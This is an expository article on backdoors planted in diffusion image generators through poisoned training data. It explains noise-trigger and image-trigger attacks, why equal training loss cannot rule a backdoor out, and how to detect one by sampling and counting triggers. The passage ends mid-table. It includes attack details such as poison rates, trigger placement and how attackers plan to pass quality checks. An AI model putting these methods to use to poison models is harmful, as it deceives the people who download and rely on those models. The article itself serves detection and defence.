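# Testing whether a diffusion model has learned a backdoor: triggers in generated samples and the limits of training loss

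## What a backdoor in a diffusion model is, and where the trigger sits

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images or other data by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download and adapt, works this way. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. Otherwise, the model behaves as its users expect.

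Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with the training data, and sometimes with the training procedure as well. A model can train on tampered data without learning what the attacker intended, so the way to test for a backdoor is to generate images and look at them. The trigger is the pattern that goes with the backdoor, such as a small patch. Published attacks put it in two different places, and what to look for in the images depends on which one the attacker chose.

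### How a diffusion model makes an image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version that most of the backdoor studies start from, usually known by its initials, DDPM. Its training begins by spoiling good images. Take a training image x_0, with pixel values between −1 and 1, and a noise image ε whose pixels are independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The forward process mixes the two:

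x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step number t runs from 1 to T, and Ho and colleagues used T = 1000. Each step adds noise with variance β_t, which rises linearly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. If α_t is 1 − β_t, then ᾱ_t is the product of all the α's up to step t, and it falls from almost 1 to almost 0. On this schedule, the image's weight at step 500 works out to about 0.28 and the noise's weight to about 0.96. By step 1000 the image's weight is about 0.006. The result is practically pure noise, which is why generation can start from pure noise.

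The network's job is to look at the mixture x_t and the step number and predict the noise that went in. Its training loss is the mean squared error of that prediction:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

ε_θ is the network's prediction, and E is the average over training images, noise draws and steps. Each round of training picks an image, a step and a noise image at random, combines them using the first formula, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Many models also receive a class label or a text prompt c. The prediction is then ε_θ(x_t, t, c), and the model can denoise towards a requested subject, such as a dog or a truck.

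This loss has no term for a trigger. It treats a patch on a training image like any other pixels, and an attacker who alters only the images need not change the formula. The optimal loss, the lowest value any model could reach, is usually above zero and unknown.

Sampling, the generation of new images, runs the process backwards. It starts from x_T, a fresh noise image, and repeats one step from t = T down to t = 1:

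x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t · z

In words, the sampler subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, rescales the result and, at every step but the last, adds a little new noise z, of size σ_t. A thousand such steps produce a picture. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe a faster sampler called DDIM, which skips steps with some loss of quality. With any sampler, users can steer the result in two main ways, by choosing the starting noise and by choosing the label or prompt if the model takes one. A condition that sets off a backdoor at generation time has to enter through one of these inputs.

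### The classifier case

The basic vocabulary comes from image classifiers, where backdoors are simpler. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied a share of the training images, added a small mark to each copy, gave the copies false labels, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In one version for handwritten digits, the mark was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in the unaltered images. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. In every pairing, the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of marked digits. Its error rate on unmarked digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's.

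Their traffic-sign classifier labeled stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time when the signs had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on them. Average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%, so the classifier would have passed a test on clean held-out photographs.

The yellow square is the trigger. The target is the output the attacker wants, here the wrong label "speed limit". The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. In the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues found that the attack already worked when marked images made up 10% of the training set.

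A classifier's trigger can only be in its input, because its output is a label, which can't contain an image patch such as a yellow square. A diffusion model takes in a noise image and outputs a picture of the same size, so a patch can be in either one.

### Noise-trigger attacks

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) adds the trigger to the input noise. A model backdoored with its method, BadDiffusion, should produce ordinary images from standard Gaussian noise, N(0, I). It should produce the target when the trigger image g is added to that noise, which changes the distribution to N(g, I). In the paper's demonstration on a dataset of celebrity faces, the trigger is a pair of eyeglasses and the target is one particular picture of a cat.

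Chou and colleagues say the attacker wants high utility, meaning the model should perform about as well as an untampered one when it starts from ordinary noise, and high specificity, meaning triggered noise should lead to the target. To get both, the attacker trains on clean examples in the usual way and on poisoned examples with an altered forward process that runs from the cat to triggered noise. In the poisoned examples, the glasses appear only at the noisy end, and the model learns to recover the cat at the clean end.

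Chen, Song and Li take a similar approach in *TrojDiff* and call the two starting points "clean noise" and "Trojan noise". They try a blended trigger, in which the starting image is 40% a picture of Hello Kitty and 60% noise, and a patch trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner where they suppress the noise almost entirely. BadDiffusion, by contrast, leaves the noise at full strength and adds the trigger on top. A tester who has only the trigger pattern therefore doesn't know how the attacker combined it with the noise.

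The targets vary too. Chen and colleagues use three:

- a class already in the training data, such as horses in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes;
- a class from outside it, such as handwritten eights;
- one fixed image, Mickey Mouse.

A tester can check for a fixed target image by comparing the output with it pixel by pixel. This doesn't work when the target is a class, such as horses, because each output may show a different horse. A person or a classifier then has to judge whether the output shows a horse.

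In both methods the ordinary user never meets the trigger, because the attacker keeps the pattern and chooses when to supply it. A model with a successful noise-trigger backdoor therefore produces normal pictures from ordinary noise, just as an untampered model does. Chou and colleagues assume a user who checks a downloaded model by its FID (Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of the statistical difference between generated and real images, where lower is better). The attacker plans to pass that check, much as the BadNets attacker plans to pass a test on a clean validation set.

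In text-to-image models, the same scheme works with trigger words in the prompt instead of a trigger in the noise. The trigger still goes in at the start, and the model should produce something other than the trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) traces a line of such attacks from BadT2I, which trains on samples containing trigger words, to EvilEdit, which changes a small number of the model's parameters directly. EvilEdit needs no training data, so it has no poison rate.

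### Image-trigger attacks

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, applied the BadNets method to diffusion models as directly as they could. They stamped a patch on training images from various classes and relabelled those images with a prompt for another class, such as "A photo of a garbage truck". They did not change the training loss or the sampler. After training, they sampled from ordinary noise with that prompt.

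Part of their motive was that the earlier attacks require a lot of the attacker. In their comparison, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff both need changes to the training data, the training objective and the sampling process. This slightly overstates what BadDiffusion needs, because its sampler differs from the standard one only in the starting noise, while TrojDiff changes the denoising step. Still, an attacker who can only add bad images to a public dataset cannot carry out either attack as designed.

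Pan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model still works normally on other prompts and either of two things happens on the target prompt. The model may generate an image that doesn't match the prompt, such as something other than a garbage truck when asked for one, or an image that matches but contains the patch. The second outcome is more surprising, because none of the genuine garbage trucks in the training set had a patch. They also report that the patch appears more often in generated images than in the corresponding training images, which they call trigger amplification.

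In another attack in this family, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, stamp the trigger on images of one class, keep their correct labels and, in the basic version, train with the standard loss. When a user asks for that class, the generated images should look right and contain the trigger. For every other class, the model should behave normally. An ordinary request for, say, an aeroplane therefore activates the backdoor, and the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the noise.

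The attacker wants a classifier that the user trains on the generated pictures to mislabel images. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with the aeroplane class, and should then label any image bearing the trigger "aeroplane". The trigger in the generated pictures is a means to that wrong label, whereas Pan and colleagues treat a contaminated picture as a harm in itself. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) also distinguishes a backdoor that stays inside one generator from one that spreads through its samples. It adds that the evidence for such spread comes mostly from diffusion models, so we can't assume it applies to flow-based generators, a related family.

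The same poison rate can describe very different datasets. Pan and colleagues, like Chou and colleagues, count poisoned images as a share of the whole training set. If the set has ten classes of equal size and the attacker poisons 10% of it, relabelling all the poisoned images as garbage trucks, then half of the images with that label carry the trigger. In the formal statement of their attack, Lu and colleagues stamp the trigger on every image of the chosen class, which is also 10% of the whole set if there are ten equal classes. Readers therefore can't tell from "10%" alone whether the trigger appears in half of the training examples for the poisoned class or in all of them.

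### What "contains the trigger" can mean

The phrase "samples generated from noise that contain the trigger" is ambiguous. If the noise contains the trigger, the tester is running a noise-trigger attack and checking whether the target appears. If the samples contain the trigger, the noise was probably ordinary, and the tester is counting trigger patches in the output. These are different experiments, and the same image can count as success in one and failure in the other.

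If a BadDiffusion model starts from noise with the eyeglasses added and produces a face wearing glasses, the attack has failed, because the attacker wanted a cat. If the attacker had instead stamped those glasses on training photographs, hoping they would reappear in generated images, the same face would suggest that the attack had worked. But a clean model trained on faces will also generate glasses sometimes, because some people wear them. A count of glasses therefore means little without the count from a control model that has the same architecture and training but no poisoned examples.

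Image-trigger attacks are meant to produce a visible trigger in the output, but noise-trigger attacks usually aren't. The exceptions include two targets that Chou and colleagues tested, "NoShift" and "Shift", which are the trigger's own pattern, either in the same place or moved towards the upper left. A grey box in the output is then the target, which looks like the trigger.

The *BackdoorDM* benchmark (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the output the attacker wants: a fixed image, an image with a patch on it, an added object, a replaced object, or a changed style. In the patch category, the visible patch is the target, and the trigger is whatever in the input makes the model produce it. The benchmark puts the method of Pan and colleagues in this category, although their paper calls the patch a "trigger". Neither usage is wrong, but a tester has to establish what output the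 attacker wanted before deciding whether a patch in an image suggests that the attack worked.

In the table, "trigger" means the pattern in the noise or in the training images. The table excludes cases where the target is made to look like the trigger. Its entries for image-trigger attacks apply when the user has asked for the poisoned class.

| Starting noise | Normal image comes out | Image with the trigger comes out | Target comes out |
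|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **Noise-trigger attack:** intended; the backdoor stays hidden. **Image-trigger attack:** not intended; the trigger did not reappear. | **Noise-trigger attack:** not intended. **Image-trigger attack:** intended. | **Noise-trigger attack:** not intended; it would give the backdoor away. **Image-trigger attack:** for Pan and colleagues, a picture that does not match its prompt also counts as success; for Lu and colleagues, the target is a classifier's wrong label and cannot appear at this stage. |
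| Triggered | **Noise-trigger attack:** not intended; the attack failed. **Image-trigger attack:** no intended result, since the attack does not use triggered noise. | **Noise-trigger attack:** not intended; the attack failed, even though the trigger is visible. **Image-trigger attack:** no intended result. | **Noise-trigger attack:** intended. **Image-trigger attack:** no intended result. |

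## Why equal training loss does not settle the question

A diffusion model trained on poisoned data can end with the same training loss as a model trained on clean data, whether it learned the poisoned examples along with everything else or ignored them. A tester who suspects tampering therefore cannot tell which happened by comparing losses alone, without generating images.

"The same loss" can also refer to three different comparisons:

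- two training runs, one on clean data and one on poisoned data, each scored on its own training set;
- one poisoned model, scored separately on clean and on poisoned examples;
- a poisoned model and a clean control model, both scored on the same clean test images.

Two runs being compared differ in their data as well as their models. Equal loss could mean that both models fit their data equally well, that the poisoned set is easier but its model fits it worse, or that there are too few poisoned examples to change the average. Equal loss on clean and poisoned examples within one model is also ambiguous, because one group may be much easier than the other.

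Equal loss on the same clean test images shows that the two models denoise clean images about equally well. But those images contain no trigger, and this result is close to the high utility that the attacker described by Chou and colleagues wants.

### Optimal loss and excess loss

Even a perfect model has some loss, because a noisy image usually doesn't determine the noise that was added. For example, suppose a dataset contains single-pixel images, half black (−1) and half white (+1), and each pixel is mixed with noise in equal weights (ᾱ_t = 0.5). If the mixture is exactly 0, either the pixel was white and the noise was −1, or the pixel was black and the noise was +1. Both are equally likely, so the best guess any network can make for the noise is 0, which has a squared error of 1 in either case.

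In general, the best prediction is the average of all the noises that could have produced the mixture, weighted by their probability. Write it as ε\* = E[ε | x_t, t], with the label c added to the condition if the model takes one. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, derive this by adding and subtracting ε\* inside the squared error:

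E‖ε − ε_θ‖² = E‖ε − ε\*‖² + E‖ε\* − ε_θ‖² + 2E⟨ε − ε\*, ε\* − ε_θ⟩

The last term is zero. For any given mixture, ε\* − ε_θ is fixed, and ε − ε\* averages to zero by the definition of ε\*. That leaves two terms:

training loss = optimal loss + excess loss

The optimal loss, E‖ε − ε\*‖², depends only on the data and the noise schedule, not on the network. Only the excess loss, E‖ε\* − ε_θ‖², measures what the model has failed to learn. It is the average squared distance between the network's prediction and the best possible one.

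Two runs with equal training loss have equal excess loss only if their optimal losses are also equal. Poisoning changes the data, so it can change the optimal loss. When two models are evaluated on the same examples, the optimal loss is the same for both, so any difference in their losses is a difference in excess loss.

### Estimating the optimal loss

Xu and colleagues show how to estimate the optimal loss from the training set, without training a model. They measure error in the reconstructed image instead of in the predicted noise, and a simple factor, given below, converts one into the other. At a given noise level, the optimal loss is then

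E‖x_0‖² − E‖E[x_0 | x_t]‖²

This is the variance of the clean image given the noisy one. It is positive unless there is no noise or the dataset consists of a single image.

Computing the first term takes one pass through the data. For the second, Xu and colleagues add noise to a training image, then average all the training images, weighting each by how likely it was to have produced that noisy result. They do this for two to three times as many noisy images as there are training images. Each average uses the whole training set, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the set's size.

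For large datasets, they average over a random subset instead. At low noise, this fails if the subset omits the image that the noisy one was made from, because that image should get nearly all the weight. Making the noisy images only from members of the subset avoids this, but the source is then always present, so denoising looks easier than it is and the estimate comes out too low. Their final estimator keeps the source image and reduces its weight by a constant factor. They checked it on CIFAR-10 and FFHQ-64 (small face photographs), where the full calculation was also feasible, and the corrected estimates stayed very close to the full ones.

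On all three datasets they examined, the optimal image error was close to zero at low noise, rose quickly beyond a certain noise level, and then levelled off at the variance of the data. The rise began at a lower noise level for CIFAR-10 than for the other two. Most of the mainstream models they compared still had a large excess loss at intermediate noise levels (roughly steps 40 to 630 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues).

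Subtracting the optimal loss from the total loss can change the conclusions. Xu and colleagues tested how closely loss follows a power law in the amount of computation for models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters. At one high noise level, the correlation was 0.82 for total loss and 0.94 for excess loss, which is the loss left after the subtraction.

Even excess loss has no simple relation to image quality. Around the noise level where the optimal loss starts to rise, models with more excess loss had better FID scores. Models with less excess loss had better scores only at lower noise levels.

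A tester with both training sets could run this estimator on each and compare the excess losses, but someone who has only downloaded the model can't, because the estimator requires the training data.

### When the poisoned examples are easier

A dataset of one image has an optimal loss of zero, and some attacks come close to creating such a dataset. In a noise-trigger attack with a fixed target, every poisoned example has the same trigger and the same clean image, such as one picture of a cat. If the noisy input reveals the trigger, the clean image must be the cat, so the network can subtract the contributions of the cat and the trigger from the input and recover the noise exactly. The optimal loss on these examples is therefore close to zero. BadDiffusion modifies the loss for its poisoned examples, but the same reasoning applies.

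For such an attack, equal loss on clean and poisoned examples is a sign that the model has learned the poisoned examples much less well than the clean ones. Suppose the optimal loss on clean examples is 0.028 and the model's loss on them is 0.030, an excess of 0.002. If the model's loss on poisoned examples is also 0.030, nearly all of it is excess, because the optimal loss on those examples is close to zero.

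With the same figures, two runs can end at the same total loss but have different excess losses. If the attacker poisons 10% of the whole training set, the optimal loss falls to about 0.9 × 0.028 = 0.0252. A clean run that ends at 0.030 has an excess loss of 0.002, while a poisoned run that ends at 0.030 has an excess loss of 0.0048. If the poisoned run had learned the backdoor perfectly and fitted its clean examples as well as the clean run did, it would have ended at about 0.027.

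In image-trigger attacks, the stamped photographs still differ from one another everywhere outside the patch, so their optimal loss is close to that of clean photographs. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, three for each pixel, and a 3 × 3 patch covers 27 of them. If every value contributes equally to the optimal loss, making those 27 perfectly predictable lowers it by 0.9%. A model that has learned the trigger should therefore have nearly equal loss on clean and stamped images, but a model that has ignored the trigger may as well.

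### Few examples and few pixels

A poisoned run averages its loss over all its examples. *GoodDiffusion* (2026), a paper on copyright protection, writes the total loss in backdoor training as

L_total = (1 − π) · L_clean + π · L_poisoned

where π is the poison rate, here a share of the whole training set. Suppose that π is 1%, the loss on clean examples is 0.030 and the loss on poisoned examples is 0.036. These are illustrative numbers. The mean is 0.99 × 0.030 + 0.01 × 0.036 = 0.03006. The model does 20% worse on the poisoned examples, and the mean rises by 0.2%. If the loss on poisoned examples were 0.060, twice the clean value, the mean would still be only 0.0303. A tester would need to know how much two clean runs differ from each other before reading anything into a change that small.

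The loss also gives little weight to image errors at high noise. Rearranging the formula for the forward process gives the clean image that a noise prediction implies:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

Comparing this with the true image x_0 gives the conversion between the two kinds of error:

‖ε − ε_θ‖² = [ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)] · ‖x_0 − x̂_0‖²

At ᾱ_t = 0.01, around step 670 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the factor ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t) is 0.0101, so a squared error in the predicted image adds only about a hundredth of its value to the loss. At ᾱ_t = 0.9 the factor is 9, but the patch is plainly visible in the input, and a network can reconstruct it without having learned anything about the trigger. Knowledge of the trigger matters most at high noise, where the input doesn't settle whether the finished image will have a patch.

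For example, suppose a set of 32 × 32 colour images all have a black corner, and 10% of them have a white 3 × 3 patch stamped there. If black is −1 and white is +1, a network that ignores the trigger and always predicts black in that corner is off by 2 on each of the patch's 27 values in a stamped image. The squared error, averaged over the whole image, is 27 × 4 / 3,072 = 0.0352. Multiplying by 0.0101 gives a noise error of 0.000355 on each stamped image.

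How much of this is excess loss depends on how well the trigger's presence can be determined from the input and the label. If either shows for certain whether the trigger is present, the best possible network makes no error in the corner, and all of the 0.000355 is excess. Only 10% of the images are stamped, so the mean loss is higher by 0.000036.

If nothing shows whether the trigger is present, the best prediction is the average of 10% white and 90% black, which is −0.8. The network that predicts −1 is only 0.2 away from it on every image, so the squared difference is 0.04. This raises its loss by 27 × 0.04 / 3,072 × 0.0101, or 0.0000036.

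At this noise level, ignoring the trigger completely adds between about 0.0000036 and 0.000036 to the mean loss. That is about 0.01% to 0.1% of the 0.030 loss in the dilution example.

The label affects where in this range an attack falls. In the formal setup of Lu and colleagues, the network can tell from the label whether an image carries the trigger, so the higher figure applies. In the attack of Pan and colleagues, sometimes only half of the images with the target label carry the trigger. If the network has no other information about which ones do, the figure is about 0.000018.

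The difference is no easier to detect on clean test images. A network that has learned that 10% of the images have a patch, but can't tell which, predicts −0.8 in the corner, which is off by 0.2 on a clean image. This error raises its loss on the clean test set by 0.0000036 at the same noise level.

### Whether the loss reflects how often the trigger occurs

There is also a theoretical reason why a model with low loss may get the frequency of a trigger wrong. Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the score, the gradient of the data's log probability density, because the best noise prediction is the score multiplied by −√(1 − ᾱ_t). Fitting a model by comparing scores is called score matching.

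*Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (Wenliang and Kanagawa, 2020) uses a mixture of two bell curves, one on the left and one on the right. Close to either peak, the density is very nearly that peak's curve multiplied by its share of the data. The score is the gradient of the log density. The logarithm turns the share into an added constant, which the gradient removes. The score near the left peak is therefore practically the same whether the left curve holds 10% or 90% of the data. The shares noticeably affect the score only between the curves, where there are hardly any data if the curves are far apart.

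Score matching minimises the Fisher divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of the data and the model. In one of Wenliang and Kanagawa's examples, all the data came from the left curve and the model put 99.9% of its probability on the right curve, yet the divergence was only 0.0000016. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) had already noted that score matching is insensitive to the relative size of fully separated groups.

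Clean and stamped images can form two such groups, with the poison rate as the share of stamped images. A network could then denoise both kinds well and still generate stamped images much too often or too rarely. The trigger amplification that Pan and colleagues report is an error in this share, but that doesn't show that score matching caused it.

A good reply to this argument is that diffusion models train at many noise levels. Enough noise makes separate groups overlap, and the score then depends on each group's share of the data. Wenliang and Kanagawa acknowledged that training a sequence of scores had produced very impressive samples.

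Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, work out how much the extra noise levels help. Their sensitivity index is the smallest ratio of the excess loss caused by a wrong share to the squared error in that share. When the index is large, a small excess loss guarantees a nearly correct share. For two bell curves nine standard deviations apart, the index was at least 0.37, so the squared error in the share was at most about 2.7 times the excess loss.

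Another test of the idea used handwritten ones and eights, first compressed with a separate network. Ones made up 40% of the data. The relative error in their share of the generated samples was 1% with a standard noise schedule and 31% with a schedule that reduced the index by a factor of ten, although the digits looked about equally good.

*Backdoor Sentinel* cites earlier work in which backdoor behaviour remained stable across samplers and noise schedules. This suggests that an attack still works when the schedule changes, but the share of images with a patch may shift. A tester counting triggers should therefore use the same schedule for the suspect model and its clean control.

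The reply weakens the blindness argument, but average training loss is still not a good test. The index refers to squared error summed over all the values in an image, whereas the training loss here is a mean per value. Suppose a model generates the trigger in 20% of its images when the correct share is 10%. With an index of 0.37, the summed excess loss is at least 0.37 × 0.1² = 0.0037, or about 0.0000012 per value across 3,072 values. This estimate applies a bound for bell curves to images, so it is reliable to an order of magnitude at most.

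The patch illustration supports the same conclusion. An image with a black corner and the same image with a white corner are about 31 noise standard deviations apart at ᾱ_t = 0.9, but about one apart at ᾱ_t = 0.01. Their noisy versions therefore overlap mainly at high noise, where the loss gives image errors little weight.

Researchers still disagree about how far training at many noise levels solves the problem. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) points out that the groups stay separate at some noise levels. It argues that training may therefore remain insensitive to the groups' shares, since it averages over all levels. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves, more narrowly, that in a mixture of regression models the training signal about the shares vanishes at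 any fixed noise level as the groups move apart. This doesn't contradict Dennehy and colleagues, who rely on several noise levels.

### Likelihood and the quality of samples

Older work on likelihood contains a similar warning. Likelihood is the probability density that a model assigns to real data, and the diffusion loss is a reweighted version of a bound on it. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a mixture that draws 1% of its samples from an excellent model and 99% from a bad one, such as a white-noise generator, so nearly all its samples are useless.

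For any real image, though, the mixture's density is at least a hundredth of the excellent model's, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most ln 100, about 4.61 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). By comparison, the log-likelihoods of different models on CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats. Conversely, a table of stored training images produces convincing samples but has poor likelihood on new images.

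*On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) cites Theis and colleagues for the point that a model can get the proportions of different groups completely wrong and still have high likelihood. This is closer to the backdoor case. Suppose that 1% of the training images carry a trigger and a model gives this group a hundredth of its correct probability. The average log-likelihood falls by less than 0.05 nats per image, but the trigger almost disappears from the samples.

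The mismatch persists in newer models. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that models with better log-likelihood often have slightly worse FID. None of these studies tested backdoors, but they show that a model can have a good average score without producing the right mix of samples.

### The evidence from classifiers

The best evidence for using loss comes from image classifiers. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set with each of nine attacks and plotted the average loss on clean and poisoned examples separately. For all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the data). For six, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster for attacks with higher success rates and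 at higher poison rates.

Their explanation is that the trigger is an easy clue to the label, so the network can learn "yellow square means speed limit" much sooner than it can learn to recognise difficult photographs.

Even in classifiers, Li and colleagues couldn't just remove the examples with low loss. Some poisoned examples kept a high loss and would have stayed in the training set, and some attacks succeeded with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After about 20 epochs, many clean examples also had low loss. Their defence raises an example's loss during early training whenever it falls below a threshold, which makes the poisoned examples stand out because the model learns them faster. It then isolates the examples with the lowest losses, for instance 1% of the training set, and uses them to make the model unlearn the link between the trigger and the label.

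No published work appears to have tested whether the loss on poisoned examples also falls faster when a diffusion model trains. It plausibly would in a noise-trigger attack with a fixed target, because the network has only one image to learn and the optimal loss is near zero. In an image-trigger attack, the network still has to denoise a whole photograph, and a small patch makes up less than 1% of the values, so the loss on stamped images should fall at about the same rate as the loss on clean ones. Recording the two losses separately during training would test both predictions.

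### Loss comparisons that do inform

A tester who knows the trigger and can run the model's noise predictor can learn much more from the loss without the averaging that hides the trigger. For an image-trigger attack, the tester compares the loss on a clean image with the loss on a copy stamped with the trigger, using the same noise, step number and label for both. The shared noise removes much of the random variation from the comparison. In one version of their attack, Lu and colleagues add a training term that pushes these paired losses apart in either direction, so a gap alone doesn't show which image the model denoises better.

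The tester should also keep the noise levels separate and measure the error only inside the patch. In the illustration at ᾱ_t = 0.01, ignoring the trigger added at most 0.000036 to the error averaged over all images and all 3,072 values. Averaging over only the stamped images makes this difference ten times larger, and averaging over only the 27 values in the patch multiplies it by another 114. The result is 0.040, which is much easier to measure. Converting the predicted noise back into an image makes the difference visible, since the patch is either white or black.

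The remaining step is to run the same stamped images and the same noise through a clean control model. Both models then have the same optimal loss, so the tester can compare their losses without estimating it. At low noise, the control should reconstruct the patch too, because the patch is visible in the input. As the noise increases, the control should lose the patch sooner than a model that has learned the trigger. If the suspect model does better than the control inside the patch over some range of noise levels, but no better on clean images, that is evidence that it has learned the trigger.

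Training several control models from different random starting points would show how large a difference can arise by chance. Repeating the test with a patch that appeared in neither training set also helps, because the suspect model may be better at reconstructing small patches in general.

If the suspect model's loss inside the patch matches the controls' at every noise level, that is much stronger evidence against a learned trigger than an equal average loss. For a noise-trigger attack with a fixed target, the tester can check whether the suspect model's loss on poisoned examples approaches zero while the control's stays high. This check requires knowing how the attacker combined the trigger with the noise.

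In all these tests, the noisy input comes from an example that already contains the trigger, whereas an ordinary user starts from noise without a trigger. A model may denoise stamped images very well and still rarely generate one from ordinary noise, so the tester has to generate images and count how many are stamped.

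## Sampling from ordinary noise and counting the trigger

A tester who suspects a particular trigger can check for an image-trigger backdoor by generating many pictures from ordinary noise and counting how many contain the trigger. The share that do is the trigger rate. The tester repeats this with a clean control model. Once a control model exists, the test requires only the ability to run both models.

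### Generating the images

The tester first chooses which prompts or classes to sample. These have to include the suspected target class, because an attack that works as planned leaves the other classes clean. They should also include some other classes, since without them the tester can't show that the model ties the trigger to one prompt. The trigger can also spread to classes the attacker didn't target, as it did when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion only on poisoned images of golf balls.

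The random seeds, sampler and guidance weight should also be the same for both models. The seed fixes the starting noise. Guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt: at each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference between the two predictions according to the guidance weight. In the experiments described below, changing only the sampler or only the guidance weight shifted the trigger rate by more than 20 percentage points, so a difference in settings could easily be mistaken for a difference between models.

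The control model then generates the same number of images from the same prompts. Someone who has downloaded a fine-tuned model may have no true control, only the public model it came from. Any difference between the two models could come from the fine-tuning photographs or from poisoning.

### Testing the detector

Inspecting thousands of images by eye is tedious, so the tester usually needs a detector, a program that decides whether an image contains the trigger. For a fixed patch, the detector can compare one corner of the image with the known pattern. If the patch moves or blurs, a trained classifier is likely to work better.

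The tester needs to know the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of images with the trigger that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of images without the trigger that it flags. The tester can estimate both using the control model's images. These images contain no trigger, so every flag is a false alarm. To estimate sensitivity, the tester can paste the trigger onto copies of them and measure the share that the detector flags.

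A pasted patch is probably cleaner than one drawn by a diffusion model, so this estimate may be too high. A person should also check a random selection of images from both models, including some the detector didn't flag, without knowing which model made each one.

### From flagged images to a trigger rate

Suppose a detector with 95% sensitivity flags 80 of 1,000 images from the suspect model and 12 of 1,000 from the control. The raw rate of 8.0% includes some false alarms and leaves out some triggers that the detector missed. If r is the true trigger rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then on average

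share flagged = s · r + f · (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (share flagged − f) / (s − f) = (0.080 − 0.012) / (0.95 − 0.012) ≈ 0.072

The corrected trigger rate is about 7.2%. Allowing for chance variation in both counts, the standard error is about 0.98 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 5.3% to 9.2%.

That interval assumes the detector's sensitivity is exactly 95%. The sampling error from measuring it on only 200 stamped images would hardly widen the interval, but bias in the measurement matters more. If the detector finds only 70% of the patches the model draws, the same counts imply a trigger rate of 9.9%.

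The correction also assumes that the control's 12 hits are false alarms. With a trigger such as eyeglasses, those hits may be real glasses on ordinary faces. The tester should then report the excess over the control. If the detector raises no false alarms, the excess is 0.068 / 0.95, again about 7.2 percentage points.

### What a count of zero rules out

A detector that flags nothing in 1,000 images hasn't shown that the trigger never appears. The usual 95% upper bound is the trigger rate at which 1,000 images would all lack the trigger only 5% of the time:

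(1 − r)^1000 = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.0030

The bound is therefore about 0.3%, or 0.31% after allowing for 95% sensitivity. When there are zero hits, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of images.

If a trigger appears in 0.1% of outputs, a test of 1,000 images will miss it entirely about 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37), even with a perfect detector. The tester needs about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

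These figures apply to each prompt separately. If the tester spreads 1,000 images evenly over ten classes, each class gets 100, and finding no triggers in those 100 only rules out rates above about 3% for that class. A trigger tied to one class could appear in 2% of its images and go unseen.

False alarms make rare triggers harder to find. If a detector wrongly flags about 12 images in 1,000, one real trigger would raise the count only to about 13, which would look like the control's count. A person looking through the flagged images could still find it. Even a large, careful count can be zero for other reasons, such as a trigger that the tester didn't think to look for.

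### The experiment by Pan and colleagues

Pan and colleagues poisoned diffusion models with mislabelled images that contained a trigger, then counted the triggers in the models' output. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, which has ten classes of photographs, and on Caltech15, which has 15 classes of 200 photographs each. The target class was garbage trucks for ImageNette and binoculars for Caltech15. They also trained a smaller diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10, with deer as the target class.

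One trigger was a black and white square a tenth the size of the image. The other was a picture of Hello Kitty added to the photograph at 20% strength. The poison rates were 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the whole training set. On ImageNette, the triggered images showed fish, churches and other subjects, and the real garbage trucks had no trigger.

For each fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, the researchers generated 1,000 images with the target prompt at a guidance weight of 5. One classifier checked whether each image matched the prompt and another checked whether it contained the trigger, which sorted the images into four groups. The table shows the results at a 10% poison rate, alongside the CIFAR-10 shares for comparison. The second column gives the share of target-label training images that contained the trigger.

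| Dataset and trigger | Trigger in training images | Trigger, wrong content | Trigger, right content | No trigger, wrong content | No trigger, right content | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 49.6% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 0.5% | 26.1% | 73.4% |
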